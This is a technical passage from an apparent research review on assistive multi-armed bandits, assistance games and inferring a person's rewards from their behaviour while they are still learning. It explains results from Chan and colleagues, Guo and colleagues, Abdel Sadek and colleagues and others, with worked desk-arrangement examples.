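The person who plays win-stay-lose-shift benefits most. The helper roughly halves their regret, from about 7.3 to 3.5. A rather poor learner with a helper therefore does almost as well as the best learner alone, who uses the Gittins index and has a regret of 3.2. This is possible because the person who plays win-stay-lose-shift stays after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0, so the helper can infer every reward from their choices.

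The Thompson sampler gains much less because they are a better learner to begin with, and because their partly random suggestions make their record harder to infer.

The loss for the Gittins index comes from the approximate training, since a helper that copied every suggestion would have done exactly as well as the person alone. There was also very little to gain, because the index is close to the best possible rule for 50 rounds that all count equally. With so little room for improvement, small errors by the network are enough to make help worse than none.

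The same sort of error probably affects the other results. In theory, the helper for win-stay-lose-shift could match the best possible bandit player, but the trained one fell about 0.3 rewards short of the Gittins index. But according to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan ran a standard POMDP solver for hours and confirmed that the trained helpers were optimal in some of the environments. A designer could avoid the Gittins loss quite easily by comparing the trained helper with plain copying in simulation and using whichever does better.

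### Chan's own criticism

Seven years after the paper, Chan regards the lock-on theorem as its main result. A helper that ignores the person's learning can prevent them from finding out what they like, and the damage doesn't fade. He also gives some credit to the use of deep reinforcement learning to find the helpers. He thinks the bound for a noisily optimal person is rather trivial and useful mainly as a check that the setting makes sense.

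His main complaint is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The paper also doesn't explain how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm, because the training method treats the problem as a black box. He would now replace several of the theorems and much of the space for experiments with one simple application that uses data from real people, even in a toy setting.

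The simplicity of the bandit model matters less for the lock-on theorem than for the positive results, because the theorem is a counterexample. If a helper can fail with two arms, one of which the person already understands, we have no reason to expect it to be safe in a richer world that contains choices like this one. In a bandit, the person can always try an arm again under the same conditions, and no choice affects which options they will have tomorrow. The consistency proof uses both facts, so it could easily fail for someone choosing a career or a course of treatment.

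Narrowing the project to bandits was also practical. Most of the experiments in the rejected version were already on bandits, and reviewers complained that this didn't match its general framework. They also asked what the takeaways were and whether any theorems supported them. Chan found the theory much easier to write for bandits alone, so the more general paper might not have contained these results.

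Other work suggests that guarantees are possible outside bandits. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent can hand decisions to an adviser, and only the adviser sees the reward. Kosoy proved that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret goes to zero. Actions change the state in her setting, which addresses a simplification that Chan and colleagues list as a limitation.

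The complaint about human data is harder to answer. The students in the door-opening game and the players who tested *AssistanceZero* all knew their goals from the start, so neither study measured how well a helper would do with someone who is still learning. In a direct test that stays close to the simulations, people could play a four-armed bandit for small payments that the helper can't see, and the researchers would compare the total payments with and without help. The helper would still need a model of how these people learn, and the gains in the table all come from helpers that had exactly the right one.

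## How much the person's choices must reveal

A person at the desk who follows win-stay-lose-shift without help loses about 75 comfortable days in every 1,000. People who followed this rule still gained the most from help in the simulations, because their choices reveal every reward to the helper.

Chan and colleagues prove that this lets a helper do as well as the best possible bandit player when rewards are either 0 or 1. The helper learns each reward one day late but before its next decision, so it can run any bandit strategy.

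In this example, the helper alternates between the two arrangements for six days and then sets up whichever has the better record.

| Day | Person suggests | Helper sets up | Comfortable? (only the person knows) | What the helper learns the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes | The person stays with A, so day 1 was good |
| 2 | A | B | No | The person leaves B, so day 2 was bad |
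| 3 | A | A | No | The person leaves A, so day 3 was bad |
| 4 | B | B | Yes | The person stays with B, so day 4 was good |
| 5 | B | A | Yes | The person stays with A, so day 5 was good |
| 6 | A | B | No | The person leaves B, so day 6 was bad |
| 7 | A | A | No | The person leaves A, so day 7 was bad |

On day 8 the person suggests B, but only because day 7 was bad. The helper knows that A has been good on two of four days and B on one of three, so it sets up A again, where the person alone would have switched to B. This helper knows the whole record, whereas the greedy person's helper could work out only part of it from six suggestions.

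The trained helper came close to this ideal, with a regret of 3.5 compared with 3.2 for the Gittins index alone. In a sample game from Chan and colleagues, it pulled almost the same arms as a near-optimal player who sees the rewards.

The person can also be a little careless. Suppose they do the opposite of what the rule says on 10% of mornings. To the helper, A then seems comfortable on 66% of days instead of 70%, and B still on 50%. A still looks better, but the helper needs more trials to be sure. By the rough long-run formula, a good strategy now loses about 26 comfortable days in 1,000 instead of 16. The careless person alone would lose about 81.

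The person doesn't need to play sensibly for the helper to do well. Chan and colleagues describe someone who always names the same arm after a reward of 1 and a different arm after a reward of 0. With four arms, this person alone would never use two of them, even if one of those was the best. A helper that knows which arm signals which reward can still do as well as the best bandit player. Few people would choose like this unless they were deliberately teaching the helper, but the example shows that how well someone does alone is a poor guide to how well they can do with help.

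### Graded rewards

The proof works only if there are two possible rewards. Suppose the person scores each day's comfort from 0 to 10 and stays with an arrangement whenever the score is at least 5. Arrangement A scores 6 every day. Arrangement B scores 10 on 70% of days and 2 on the others, an average of 7.6. The person never leaves A but leaves B after three days in ten, so the helper concludes that A is better. Observing more days won't correct this, because the choices don't show how far above 5 a score was.

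It helps if the person is more likely to stay after a better day. If the chance of staying is 60% after a score of 6 and 100% after a score of 10, the person stays with A after 60% of days and with B after 76%. The helper can now rank the two correctly, even though it still learns only whether the person stayed after each suggestion.

Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, use the same trick for simple sensors that report rewards over a weak radio link. For a reward between 0 and 1, the sensor sends a 1 with probability equal to the reward, and a 0 otherwise. The reports equal the reward on average, and an upper-confidence player who uses them has a regret bound of the same form as one who sees the exact rewards.

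The trick becomes less useful when the possible rewards cover a much wider range than they usually vary over, because the bound grows in proportion to the range. For the general case, Hanna and colleagues show that a sensor must send at least 2.2 bits per reward to keep regret within 1.5 times what it would be with exact rewards, and that 3.4 bits on average are enough. Suggesting one of four arms conveys at most two bits. The comparison is loose because these sensors have no memory, whereas one very good day could influence a person's suggestions for a week.

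A real person's chance of staying also may not rise linearly with the score. If it rises steeply between scores of 4 and 6 and hardly at all above that, a helper that doesn't know the shape of the curve will undervalue arrangements that are occasionally wonderful.

### When every choice takes effect

Suppose the person and the helper take turns, and the helper sets up A on each of its days. Three in ten of those days are still bad, and after each bad one the person chooses B the next day and has to use it. The pair therefore loses an average of 0.06 comfortable days every two days, or about 30 in 1,000, for as long as the game lasts. That is fewer than the 75 the person would lose alone, but no helper can make this pair consistent.

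In the preemptive mode, the helper can find out how yesterday went by letting the person choose. Doing so loses 0.06 comfortable days on average if the helper set up A yesterday. If it set up B, the loss is 0.1, because the person stays with B after a good day. The helper can stop checking once the evidence is clear.

Chan and colleagues found that help still reduced regret in both modes for people who played epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift or the upper credible limit, but win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its advantage.

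### A lower limit on information

To work out how much the person's choices must reveal for a helper to do well, Chan and colleagues use mutual information, the number of bits that observing one quantity gives about another. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely arms takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so identifying one of four takes two bits.

Suppose the helper pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. The person's suggestions up to that round must then satisfy

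$$I(j^*;\, h_1, \dots, h_t) \ge (1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

where $j^*$ is the best arm. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and we can derive it by asking how much uncertainty remains once we know the helper's guess.

1. At the start, identifying the best arm takes $\log_2 N$ bits, provided that every arm is equally likely to be the best.
2. Once we have the helper's guess, we need at most one more bit to learn whether it is right.
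3. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most f, we need up to $\log_2(N-1)$ further bits to learn which of the other arms is the best.
4. So after the suggestions, at most $1 + f\log_2(N-1)$ bits of uncertainty remain. The suggestions must have supplied the rest, which is at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits.

With four arms and an error rate of 10%, the bound is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. With two arms it is −0.1 bits, so it puts no constraint on the desk example.

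The bound is weak because step 2 allows a full bit for learning whether the guess is right, which is only necessary if the guess is as likely to be wrong as right. If the helper is right 90% of the time, this takes 0.47 bits on average. Using 0.47 bits instead of 1 raises the requirement to about 1.37 bits for four arms and 0.53 bits for two.

If the robot knows before it meets the person that option A suits 90% of people, it can choose A and be right 90% of the time without learning anything from the person's suggestions.

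Experience supplies information slowly, so even half a bit can take many days to gather. Suppose the helper knows that one arrangement is comfortable on 70% of days and the other on 50%, but not which is which. One day's result gives only about 0.03 bits. Even if the person's choices reveal every result, the helper needs at least 18 days before it can be right 90% of the time.

Chan and colleagues show that a person's suggestions must carry at least as many bits about their record of pulls and rewards as about the arms, because a learner can't reveal more about the arms than they have found out. If someone chooses by tossing a coin each morning, their suggestions carry no information about that record, so no helper can do better than by relying on its prior beliefs.

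The person also can't learn much if the helper always pulls the arm it infers is best, because some arms may get too few trials. Chan and colleagues conclude that such a helper can't achieve logarithmic regret, however clearly the person communicates.

Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee success, since the helper still has to interpret the choices correctly. The bound also treats all errors alike, however little they matter. Telling a 70% arrangement from a 69% one takes a great deal of information, but confusing them loses only one comfortable day in 100. Finally, the bound applies only to identifying the best arm. Estimating all the rewards from a learner's choices is a separate problem, for which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees in some cases and impossibility in others.

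### Information and regret in the simulations

For about a dozen learning rules, Chan and colleagues measured how many bits of information the first five choices gave about the best arm, and compared this with the regret over the full 50 rounds with help. Rules whose early choices gave more information tended to have lower regret (correlation −0.82).

The rules also differ in how well they perform without help, which could explain some of this correlation. But the two with the highest mutual information were the Gittins index, which performs excellently alone, and win-stay-lose-shift, which performs rather poorly.

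The set included several versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness. Epsilon-greedy people chose at random in 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of rounds. To make Thompson sampling less random, Chan and colleagues had the person average several guesses for each arm instead of using one. In both cases, people using the less random versions tended to be easier to help.

Epsilon-greedy did best without a helper when 10% of its choices were random. Those random choices are less useful when a helper can arrange trials of every arm.

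### Mistakes that depend on the reward

Randomness in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer something. Suppose everyone prefers arrangement A to arrangement B, some by one unit of comfort and others by two. A perfectly rational person always chooses A, so the helper can't tell how much they prefer it. The helper also can't tell if the person chooses at random on 10% of days and rationally on the rest, because they use A on 95% of days in either case. But under the Boltzmann model, in which worse mistakes are rarer, the person chooses A on 73% of days if the difference is one unit and on 88% if it is two, so the helper can infer the difference from how often they choose A. The size of the difference matters if, for example, A takes half an hour to set up.

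Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that this gap can be as large as possible. They construct two-action problems in which a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour identifies the reward completely, while a rational person's behaviour gives no information about it. In these problems, the people already know their reward, and the observer knows exactly how they make mistakes and can learn the exact probability of each choice.

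A similar effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A far-sighted driver merged between two cars under all four, so watching that driver gave almost no information about the reward. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching the short-sighted driver therefore gave about one of the two bits needed to tell the four rewards apart. All the drivers were simulated, and we don't know whether real people's mistakes are this informative.

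In the assistive bandit, the person's slips can therefore show how strong a preference is when they become rarer as the stakes rise, but slips that are equally likely whatever the rewards are only make the person's preferences harder to infer.

### A helper that sees what kind of day it was

The person's choices need to reveal less if the helper can observe something about the reward. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) studies a helper that sees which class each reward falls into but not what the class is worth. In the evening, the robot at the desk might see whether the person has a stiff neck, a sore back or no complaints, without knowing how much worse one is than another.

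The simulated person learns with an upper-confidence rule but has a bias against risk based on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, differences between large amounts seem smaller than they are, and small probabilities seem larger. Suppose one arm always pays 25 and another pays 100 with a 40% chance, so that the risky arm pays 40 on average. If the person values each amount at its square root, the safe arm is worth 5 to them and the risky one 0.4 × 10 = 4, so they choose the safe arm even without misjudging the odds.

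The helper knows how often each arm has produced each class of reward. It looks for the class values that explain the most of the person's past choices, reverses the bias to recover the true values, and picks the arm with the highest average value. It no longer has to infer each day's reward from the person's choices, only the value of each class.

Koller and colleagues tested this with two arms and three possible rewards, averaging over 300 games of 300 rounds each:

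| | Risky arm is better | Safe arm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Biased person alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Biased person with helper | 84.1 | 159.2 |

When the risky arm was better, the helper closed only about an eighth of the gap to the unbiased player, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the person's caution helped, and the helper made the results slightly worse by correcting it.

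This result is modest, given that the helper sees much more than the one in the assistive bandit and knows the exact parameters of the person's bias. Koller and colleagues list the person's altered exploration as a source of error they still want to reduce. The test also covers only two bandits, so it is weak evidence of how useful reward classes would be in general.

### When the person knows what they want but has to signal it

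Someone who knows their preference may still be unable to express it fully, because they have only a few actions available and those actions also have consequences. Suppose a person does six kinds of work, and each morning they put either a pen or a headset on the desk. The robot sees the object and chooses a layout. With only two objects, the person can't signal each kind of work separately, so they have to group the six kinds. The choice of object also affects the work itself. On a day of calls, putting out the pen may send the robot a clear signal but leave the person without a useful headset.

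The July 2026 paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies repeated games of this kind. In each round, the human sees their current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the preference and the two actions. A joint policy consists of two tables, one giving the human's action for each preference and the other giving the assistant's response to each action.

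The paper measures success by assistance regret:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of tables, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$, would have earned on the same sequence of preferences, and the second is what the two players actually earned. The factor α lowers the total the players must reach to have no regret. If the best pair would have earned 800 and α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, that total is about 506.

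#### Finding a good pair of tables

With 20 human actions and 10 responses, the assistant alone has 10<sup>20</sup> possible tables. We can simplify the problem a little by choosing only the assistant's table, because once it is fixed, the human should choose the action that works best for each preference.

This table is a set of pairs, each a human action and the response to it. For a given preference, the table is worth as much as its best pair. Adding a pair therefore helps only if it beats the best one already there, and it can't help a large set more than it would help a smaller part of that set. When this property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, holds, efficient methods can find approximately the best set.

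The paper's method first solves a smoother problem, in which the assistant can give fractions of several responses to the same action. It then turns the fractions into whole responses at random, which can lose some of the value. If each of ten actions has a one-in-ten chance of getting a response that suits a certain preference, the chance that none of them does is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With more actions and proportionally smaller chances, this figure approaches 1/e, or about 37%, which leaves the guaranteed 63%.

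If RP and NP are different, as conjectured, no efficient method can achieve a larger share. If they were equal, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which we choose k sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible.

In the desk example, layout 1 suits tasks 1 to 3, layout 2 suits tasks 4 to 6, and layout 3 suits tasks 2 to 5. With two objects, the robot can use only two layouts. If it starts with layout 3, which suits the most tasks, it can cover only five tasks, while layouts 1 and 2 together cover all six. We can try every combination here, but in large problems even reliably getting above 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. If an efficient pair of learners had a better guarantee, we could solve such problems by translating them into assistance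 games and letting the learners play for long enough.

This is a limit on the worst case. It doesn't mean that a person and a helper will usually lose 37% of the possible reward. In small games, they can find the best pair of tables exactly.

#### Agreeing on the tables

The human and the assistant must also reach matching tables without a shared controller. In the paper's first method, the human knows their past preferences and can work out what every combination of actions would have earned, so they compute both tables and follow their own. The assistant learns its responses by trial and error, with a separate learning algorithm for each human action.

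The assistant has to catch up every time the human changes the plan, so the method keeps changes rare. The resulting regret over T rounds, measured against 63% of the best possible reward, grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions.

In the second method, the two agree on a code before the game. Whenever the plan changes, the human performs a prearranged random sequence of actions as an alert and then uses further actions to encode the assistant's new table. With two human actions, ten responses and a million rounds, the alert takes 40 rounds and the table seven. The chance that the alert ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

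During those 47 rounds, the human's actions are unrelated to what they want at the time, so the pair may earn no reward. But the assistant no longer has to relearn its responses, and regret grows only as T<sup>1/2</sup>, up to logarithms. By the same rough count, regret is about 1,000 for a million rounds, and no method can make it grow more slowly. No one yet knows whether the two could do as well without agreeing on a code.

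#### What the assistant sees

In the paper's model section, the assistant observes the human's actions and also receives the reward after every round, so its task is easier than the helper's in the assistive bandit. The abstract, however, describes an assistant that observes only the actions.

The 63% limit still applies to an assistant that sees no rewards in these games, because any method that works without them would also work with them. The assistant in the second method doesn't use the rewards, since it reads its table from the human's actions. But for that method to work, the human has to know the reward for every combination of actions, compute the plan for both players and encode it in their actions.

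Both methods also assume the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the players do. Without this assumption, someone could choose each preference so that the assistant has at most a 50% chance of understanding it. With two human actions and three possible preferences, the best fixed pair of tables would still succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds. The players would then lose at least a sixth of a reward per round compared with that pair, however long they played.

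A person who is still learning doesn't choose their preferences to confuse the helper, so this result doesn't rule out helping them. But what they ask for depends on what the helper has already set up. At the desk, the greedy person came to prefer A only after the helper had given them several days with it. Guarantees that assume a fixed sequence of preferences don't cover a change of mind like that.

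## Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

A change of mind is also evidence about rewards. If the person at the desk goes back to A after several days of B, their experience on those days probably influenced the switch. An observer that knows how the person learns can infer some of what happened on those days.

Chan and colleagues call this problem the inverse bandit. The person pulls the arms alone, and the watcher must recover the reward parameters from seeing only which arms they pull. In the desk example, these parameters are the odds of a comfortable day with each arrangement. The watcher can't suggest anything or set anything up.

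Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" when he introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998 (noted in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, 2022). Most of the work that followed was about people who had finished learning.

### One week at the desk, two conclusions

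Suppose the person uses A on Monday, B on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and A again on Friday.

A watcher that assumes noisy optimality, with 10% of choices random, sees the person choose B on three days and A on two. The two days of A cancel two of the days of B, and the remaining day of B makes the watcher 95% sure that B is better.

Now suppose the person follows the same greedy rule as in the five-day example, staying put if there is a tie. They switch to A on Friday, so A's average must be higher than B's by then. A has had only one day, so its average is 0 or 1, and only 1 can be higher than B's. Monday was therefore good. The person stayed with B on Wednesday and Thursday, so B's average was still 1 each time, which means Tuesday and Wednesday were good too. Thursday must have been bad, because B's average had fallen below A's by Friday.

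A has therefore been comfortable on its only day, and B on two of its three days. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the watcher should expect A to be comfortable on 67% of days and B on 60%, with a 60% chance that A is better. The watcher that counted choices treated Thursday as evidence for B, although Thursday was the bad day that made the person leave B.

### Five observed choices

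In 2019, Chan and colleagues measured how much it matters to have the correct model of the learner. They simulated learners choosing among four arms, showed a watcher five of their choices, and had it calculate a probability distribution over the arms' success rates, once with the correct model and once assuming noisy optimality. They scored each distribution by the logarithm of the density it gave to the true success rates.

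| How the person chooses | Watcher has the correct model | Watcher assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Before it sees any choices, the watcher considers all combinations of success rates equally likely, so its distribution has a density of 1 everywhere and a log density of 0. A positive score therefore means that the choices moved the watcher's belief towards the true success rates, and a negative score means that they moved it away. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.49 is a density of about 1.6 at the true rates, and −0.23 is a density of about 0.8. So for three of the five learners, a watcher that assumed noisy optimality would have had a better estimate if it had seen no choices at all.

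The correct model always did better than the wrong one, but it gained almost nothing from five choices by the Thompson sampler or the upper credible limit, because both rules involve a lot of chance early on. People who follow win-stay-lose-shift or the Gittins index reveal so much that even the wrong model gained a little. For comparison, a watcher that correctly assumed noisy optimality scored 1.55, because someone who already knows the best arm can show it from the first day.

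### How exploration reveals the size of a preference

Guo and colleagues show that when a person is still learning which of two options is better, how long they keep trying the worse one can reveal how much worse it is. An observer can't learn this from someone who always uses the better option.

The easiest case is someone who tries all the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that falls clearly behind. After n trials of each arm, they allow a margin of error of $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, where T is the total number of rounds. They drop an arm once its average is at least two margins below the leader's. When they do, the difference between the two averages is almost exactly two margins. The watcher can't see the averages, but it can estimate this difference by counting the trials and calculating the margin.

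In a game of 10,000 rounds, if the person drops B after 1,842 trials, the margin is 0.1 and the gap between the arms is about 0.2. If they drop it after 461 trials, the gap is about 0.4.

A person who follows an upper-confidence rule never drops an arm completely. But when they switch between A and B, the two arms' totals of average and margin must be almost equal. The difference between the averages then equals the difference between the margins, which gives the estimator

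$$\hat{\Delta}_B = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_B}} - \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_A}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of times the person has tried A and B when they last switch from B to A. If they have tried B 300 times in nearly 10,000 rounds, the estimated gap is 0.20. If they have tried it only 100 times, the estimate is 0.39.

The watcher has to know which rule the person follows. With a gap of 0.2, the person who drops arms tries B more than 1,800 times, while the one with the upper-confidence rule tries it about 300 times. Guo and colleagues show that if the watcher uses only the total number of trials and knows only that the person learns efficiently, the watcher's error doesn't shrink however long the game lasts. If it knows the form of the rule but not how wide the person's margins are, it can still recover the gaps up to a common factor. It could then tell, for example, that B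 is twice as far behind A as C is, which is often sufficient.

Some good learners never reveal the gap. A person could choose at random for the first 464 of 10,000 rounds and then commit to the arm with the best average. If the random phase grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>, where T is the total number of rounds, their average regret goes to zero. But they stop exploring after the same number of rounds whatever the gap is, so the watcher learns only which arm had the best average.

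#### Accuracy depends on the person's regret

No watcher can estimate a rarely tried arm very precisely. For any way of learning and any estimator, Guo and colleagues construct pairs of similar bandits and prove that on at least one of each pair, the expected error for arm B is at least

$$\frac{1}{16} \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_B]}},\; 1\right)$$

Even a watcher that saw every reward would have only $n_B$ rewards from arm B to average, which limits its accuracy. The two estimators above match this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so for these learners, a watcher that sees only the choices improves almost as fast as one that sees the rewards.

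With two arms, the person's regret R is the gap Δ multiplied by the number of times they choose B. The watcher's error is therefore roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta / R}$, and halving it takes four times the regret. If the person learns efficiently, their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles their trials of B and reduces the watcher's error by only about 30%.

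The people whose choices let a helper estimate rewards accurately have already spent many days on the worse option. By the time the helper has learned enough from watching, it may have little left to improve.

In their simulations, Guo and colleagues found that the squared error fell in inverse proportion to regret, as predicted. They also applied the method to an algorithm choosing among 20 ways of charging a battery, using battery lifetimes based partly on real measurements, and the estimates improved as the record grew longer. The arms with the largest gaps were the hardest to estimate because the learner tried them least. All the learners followed rules with no randomness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people randomise, and leave randomised learners as an open problem.

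### From arms to policies

Outside a bandit problem, a person's choice often affects their later options, so they need a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learners are also useful to watch here because they get into situations that an expert would avoid. For example, a watcher can see how someone learning to drive a new racing circuit responds to danger.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version of the problem. The watcher sees how the learner behaves at several stages of training and assumes that the learner's policy improves over time through "soft" improvements. In each one, the learner estimates the value of every action under their current policy, then makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The watcher can work backwards from the new probabilities to the values, and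 from the values to a reward function. In some of the tests, an agent trained on the recovered reward did better than the learner the watcher had observed. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the method to several agents that infer one another's rewards while they are all still learning.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people don't improve constantly, since they make mistakes and sometimes get worse for a while. Ramponi and colleagues assume instead that the learner changes their policy along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Too long a step in this direction can make the policy worse, so the method doesn't require every new policy to be better.

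In the desk example, say the person's leaning towards A is a number θ, and they choose A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. When θ is 0, they choose each arrangement half the time, and the gradient is a quarter of the difference in reward between the arrangements. If they then change θ by exactly the gradient and it rises to 0.05, the difference must be 0.2. In a problem with more situations, the watcher looks for the reward function that best fits all the steps together. Ramponi and colleagues assume that this function is a weighted sum of known features, so finding the weights is an ordinary least-squares problem.

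The watcher usually can't see θ and has to estimate it from behaviour. In the desk example, the probability of A rose only from 50% to 51.25%. Telling these two probabilities apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 13,000 days of observation under each policy, which is possible with a simulated learner but not with a person.

In the 2020 tests, the gradient method recovered the reward in a small grid world from four kinds of learner, including some that didn't follow the gradient. The method from *Learning from a Learner* failed for the gradient learner and needed more steps for two of the others. The gradient method also did better on one of two simulated robots. That comparison was slightly uneven, because the gradient method started with hand-picked reward features, such as the distance the robot had just moved, while the other method had to fit a neural network.

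Ramponi and colleagues can work from recorded behaviour alone, but they need a batch of recordings from each version of the policy. A learner who updates after every attempt leaves only one recording per version. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore group consecutive recordings into bundles and treat each bundle as if a single policy had produced it. The best bundle size is a compromise, because a larger bundle contains more data but the learner changes more while producing it. They then use a neural network to find the rewards that would explain the changes from one bundle to the next. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features, but the assumptions about the learner are stricter. The learner must use REINFORCE, a gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to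 the reward that followed, with a small step size that the watcher knows.

The learners in these tests were all computer programs. Ramponi and colleagues cite some evidence that human learning resembles gradient methods, but none of these studies checked this against real people's choices.

### Assuming less about the learner

The most general results come from a May 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Stuart Russell. They ask what an observer can infer about a person's reward without knowing the learning rule, assuming only that the person's average regret goes to zero.

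The watcher can recover the best action by predicting each day that whatever the person did yesterday is best. If it had to act on its predictions, it would have the same regret as the person, plus at most 1 for the first day, when it has nothing to copy.

In general, the helper can't recover anything more. Suppose the person uses A every day. They have no regret whether A is always comfortable and B never is, or the two are equally comfortable. Both reward functions fit this behaviour, so any estimate of the gap in reward between A and B is badly wrong for at least one of them, and observing more days of A won't help. The same holds when actions change the situation.

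This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, whose learners also have an average regret that goes to zero, because their watcher knows exactly how the learner explores. That is much more informative than knowing only that the learner learns well, and the watcher uses it to infer a reward gap from the number of trials.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who follows the Boltzmann model but goes by their own estimates of the rewards, which start out wrong and converge to the true values. Here the watcher can recover the gap between any two actions, and so the whole reward function up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each one:

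$$\hat{\Delta}_{ab} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}_{ab}$ is the estimated gap between actions a and b, $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of past rounds in which the person chose them, and β is how strongly the person responds to differences in reward.

Suppose A is better than B by one unit of comfort and β is 1. Once the person knows this, they choose A on 73% of days. If they choose A and B equally often for the first 100 days because they don't know yet, they will have chosen A on about 71% of days after 1,000 days, which gives an estimated gap of 0.89. After 10,000 days the estimate is 0.99. The watcher doesn't have to decide when the person stopped learning, because the early days make up a shrinking share of the record.

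If the person's own estimates improve quickly enough, the watcher's average error over T rounds shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for problems in which actions change the situation. In that result, errors count more in situations the person visits often.

This result also depends on assumptions. The watcher has to know β, and the person has to keep choosing B on 27% of days forever, even after learning that it is worse. Those mistakes reveal the gap, just as repeated trials of a bad arm do for an upper-confidence learner. The proofs also assume that each action always gives the same reward. Whether they extend to random rewards is an open question, so they don't strictly cover a desk with good days and bad days.

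While nothing changes, a helper may need to know only the best action. But if a new cupboard makes A impossible, a helper that knows only that A was best doesn't know whether to offer B or C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar point, and want to recover rewards that still lead to good behaviour in a different environment.

### Recovering what the person currently believes

All the work so far has tried to recover the true rewards. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the person's own running estimates of the rewards, which may be wrong. These estimates determine what the person does next, and they argue that without further information, the person's choices can reveal nothing else about the reward.

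Their method is for people who choose at random but favour the arms that look better, as in Thompson sampling. Such a person has an estimate $\mu_a$ of each arm's average reward and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ about it. The estimate depends on the rewards, which the watcher can't see. But if the rewards are normally distributed with a variance the watcher knows, the watcher can calculate the uncertainty from just the person's initial beliefs and how often they have tried each arm.

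In the reference model, the probability of choosing arm a is

$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where v is a fixed S-shaped curve, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The watcher can solve this for $\mu_a$ except for the unknown κ, which is the same for every arm and disappears when we subtract one estimate from another. The gap that the person believes in is therefore

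$$\mu_A - \mu_B = \sigma_A\, v^{-1}(q_A) - \sigma_B\, v^{-1}(q_B)$$

Suppose the person scores their comfort each day, and both the scores and their initial beliefs about each arrangement have a standard deviation of 1. After 99 days of A and 24 of B, their uncertainties about A and B are 0.1 and 0.2. If v is the cumulative normal curve and they now choose A with 84% probability, they believe A is better by about 0.3. If they chose A just as often after only 24 days of A and three of B, the uncertainties would be 0.2 and 0.5, and they would believe A was better by about 0.7. Someone with less experience has to believe the difference is larger to favour A as strongly.

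Thompson sampling doesn't fit this model exactly. A Thompson sampler with the longer record who believed the gap was 0.3 would choose A 91% of the time, and the formula would then give a gap of 0.4. Petriconi and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error that depends on how far the real probabilities are from those of the reference model.

#### Two practical problems

The watcher needs to know the person's choice probabilities, but it sees only one choice at a time. Petriconi and colleagues mostly deal with this by having the learner update their beliefs only after each batch of choices, so the watcher can count choices while the probabilities stay fixed. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 choices each, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about six percentage points of the true value. Batches that large may be acceptable for software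 that updates once a night, but a person would have to make a thousand choices before learning from any of them. The watcher could instead fit a model of how the probabilities change over time, which needs no batches but adds another assumption.

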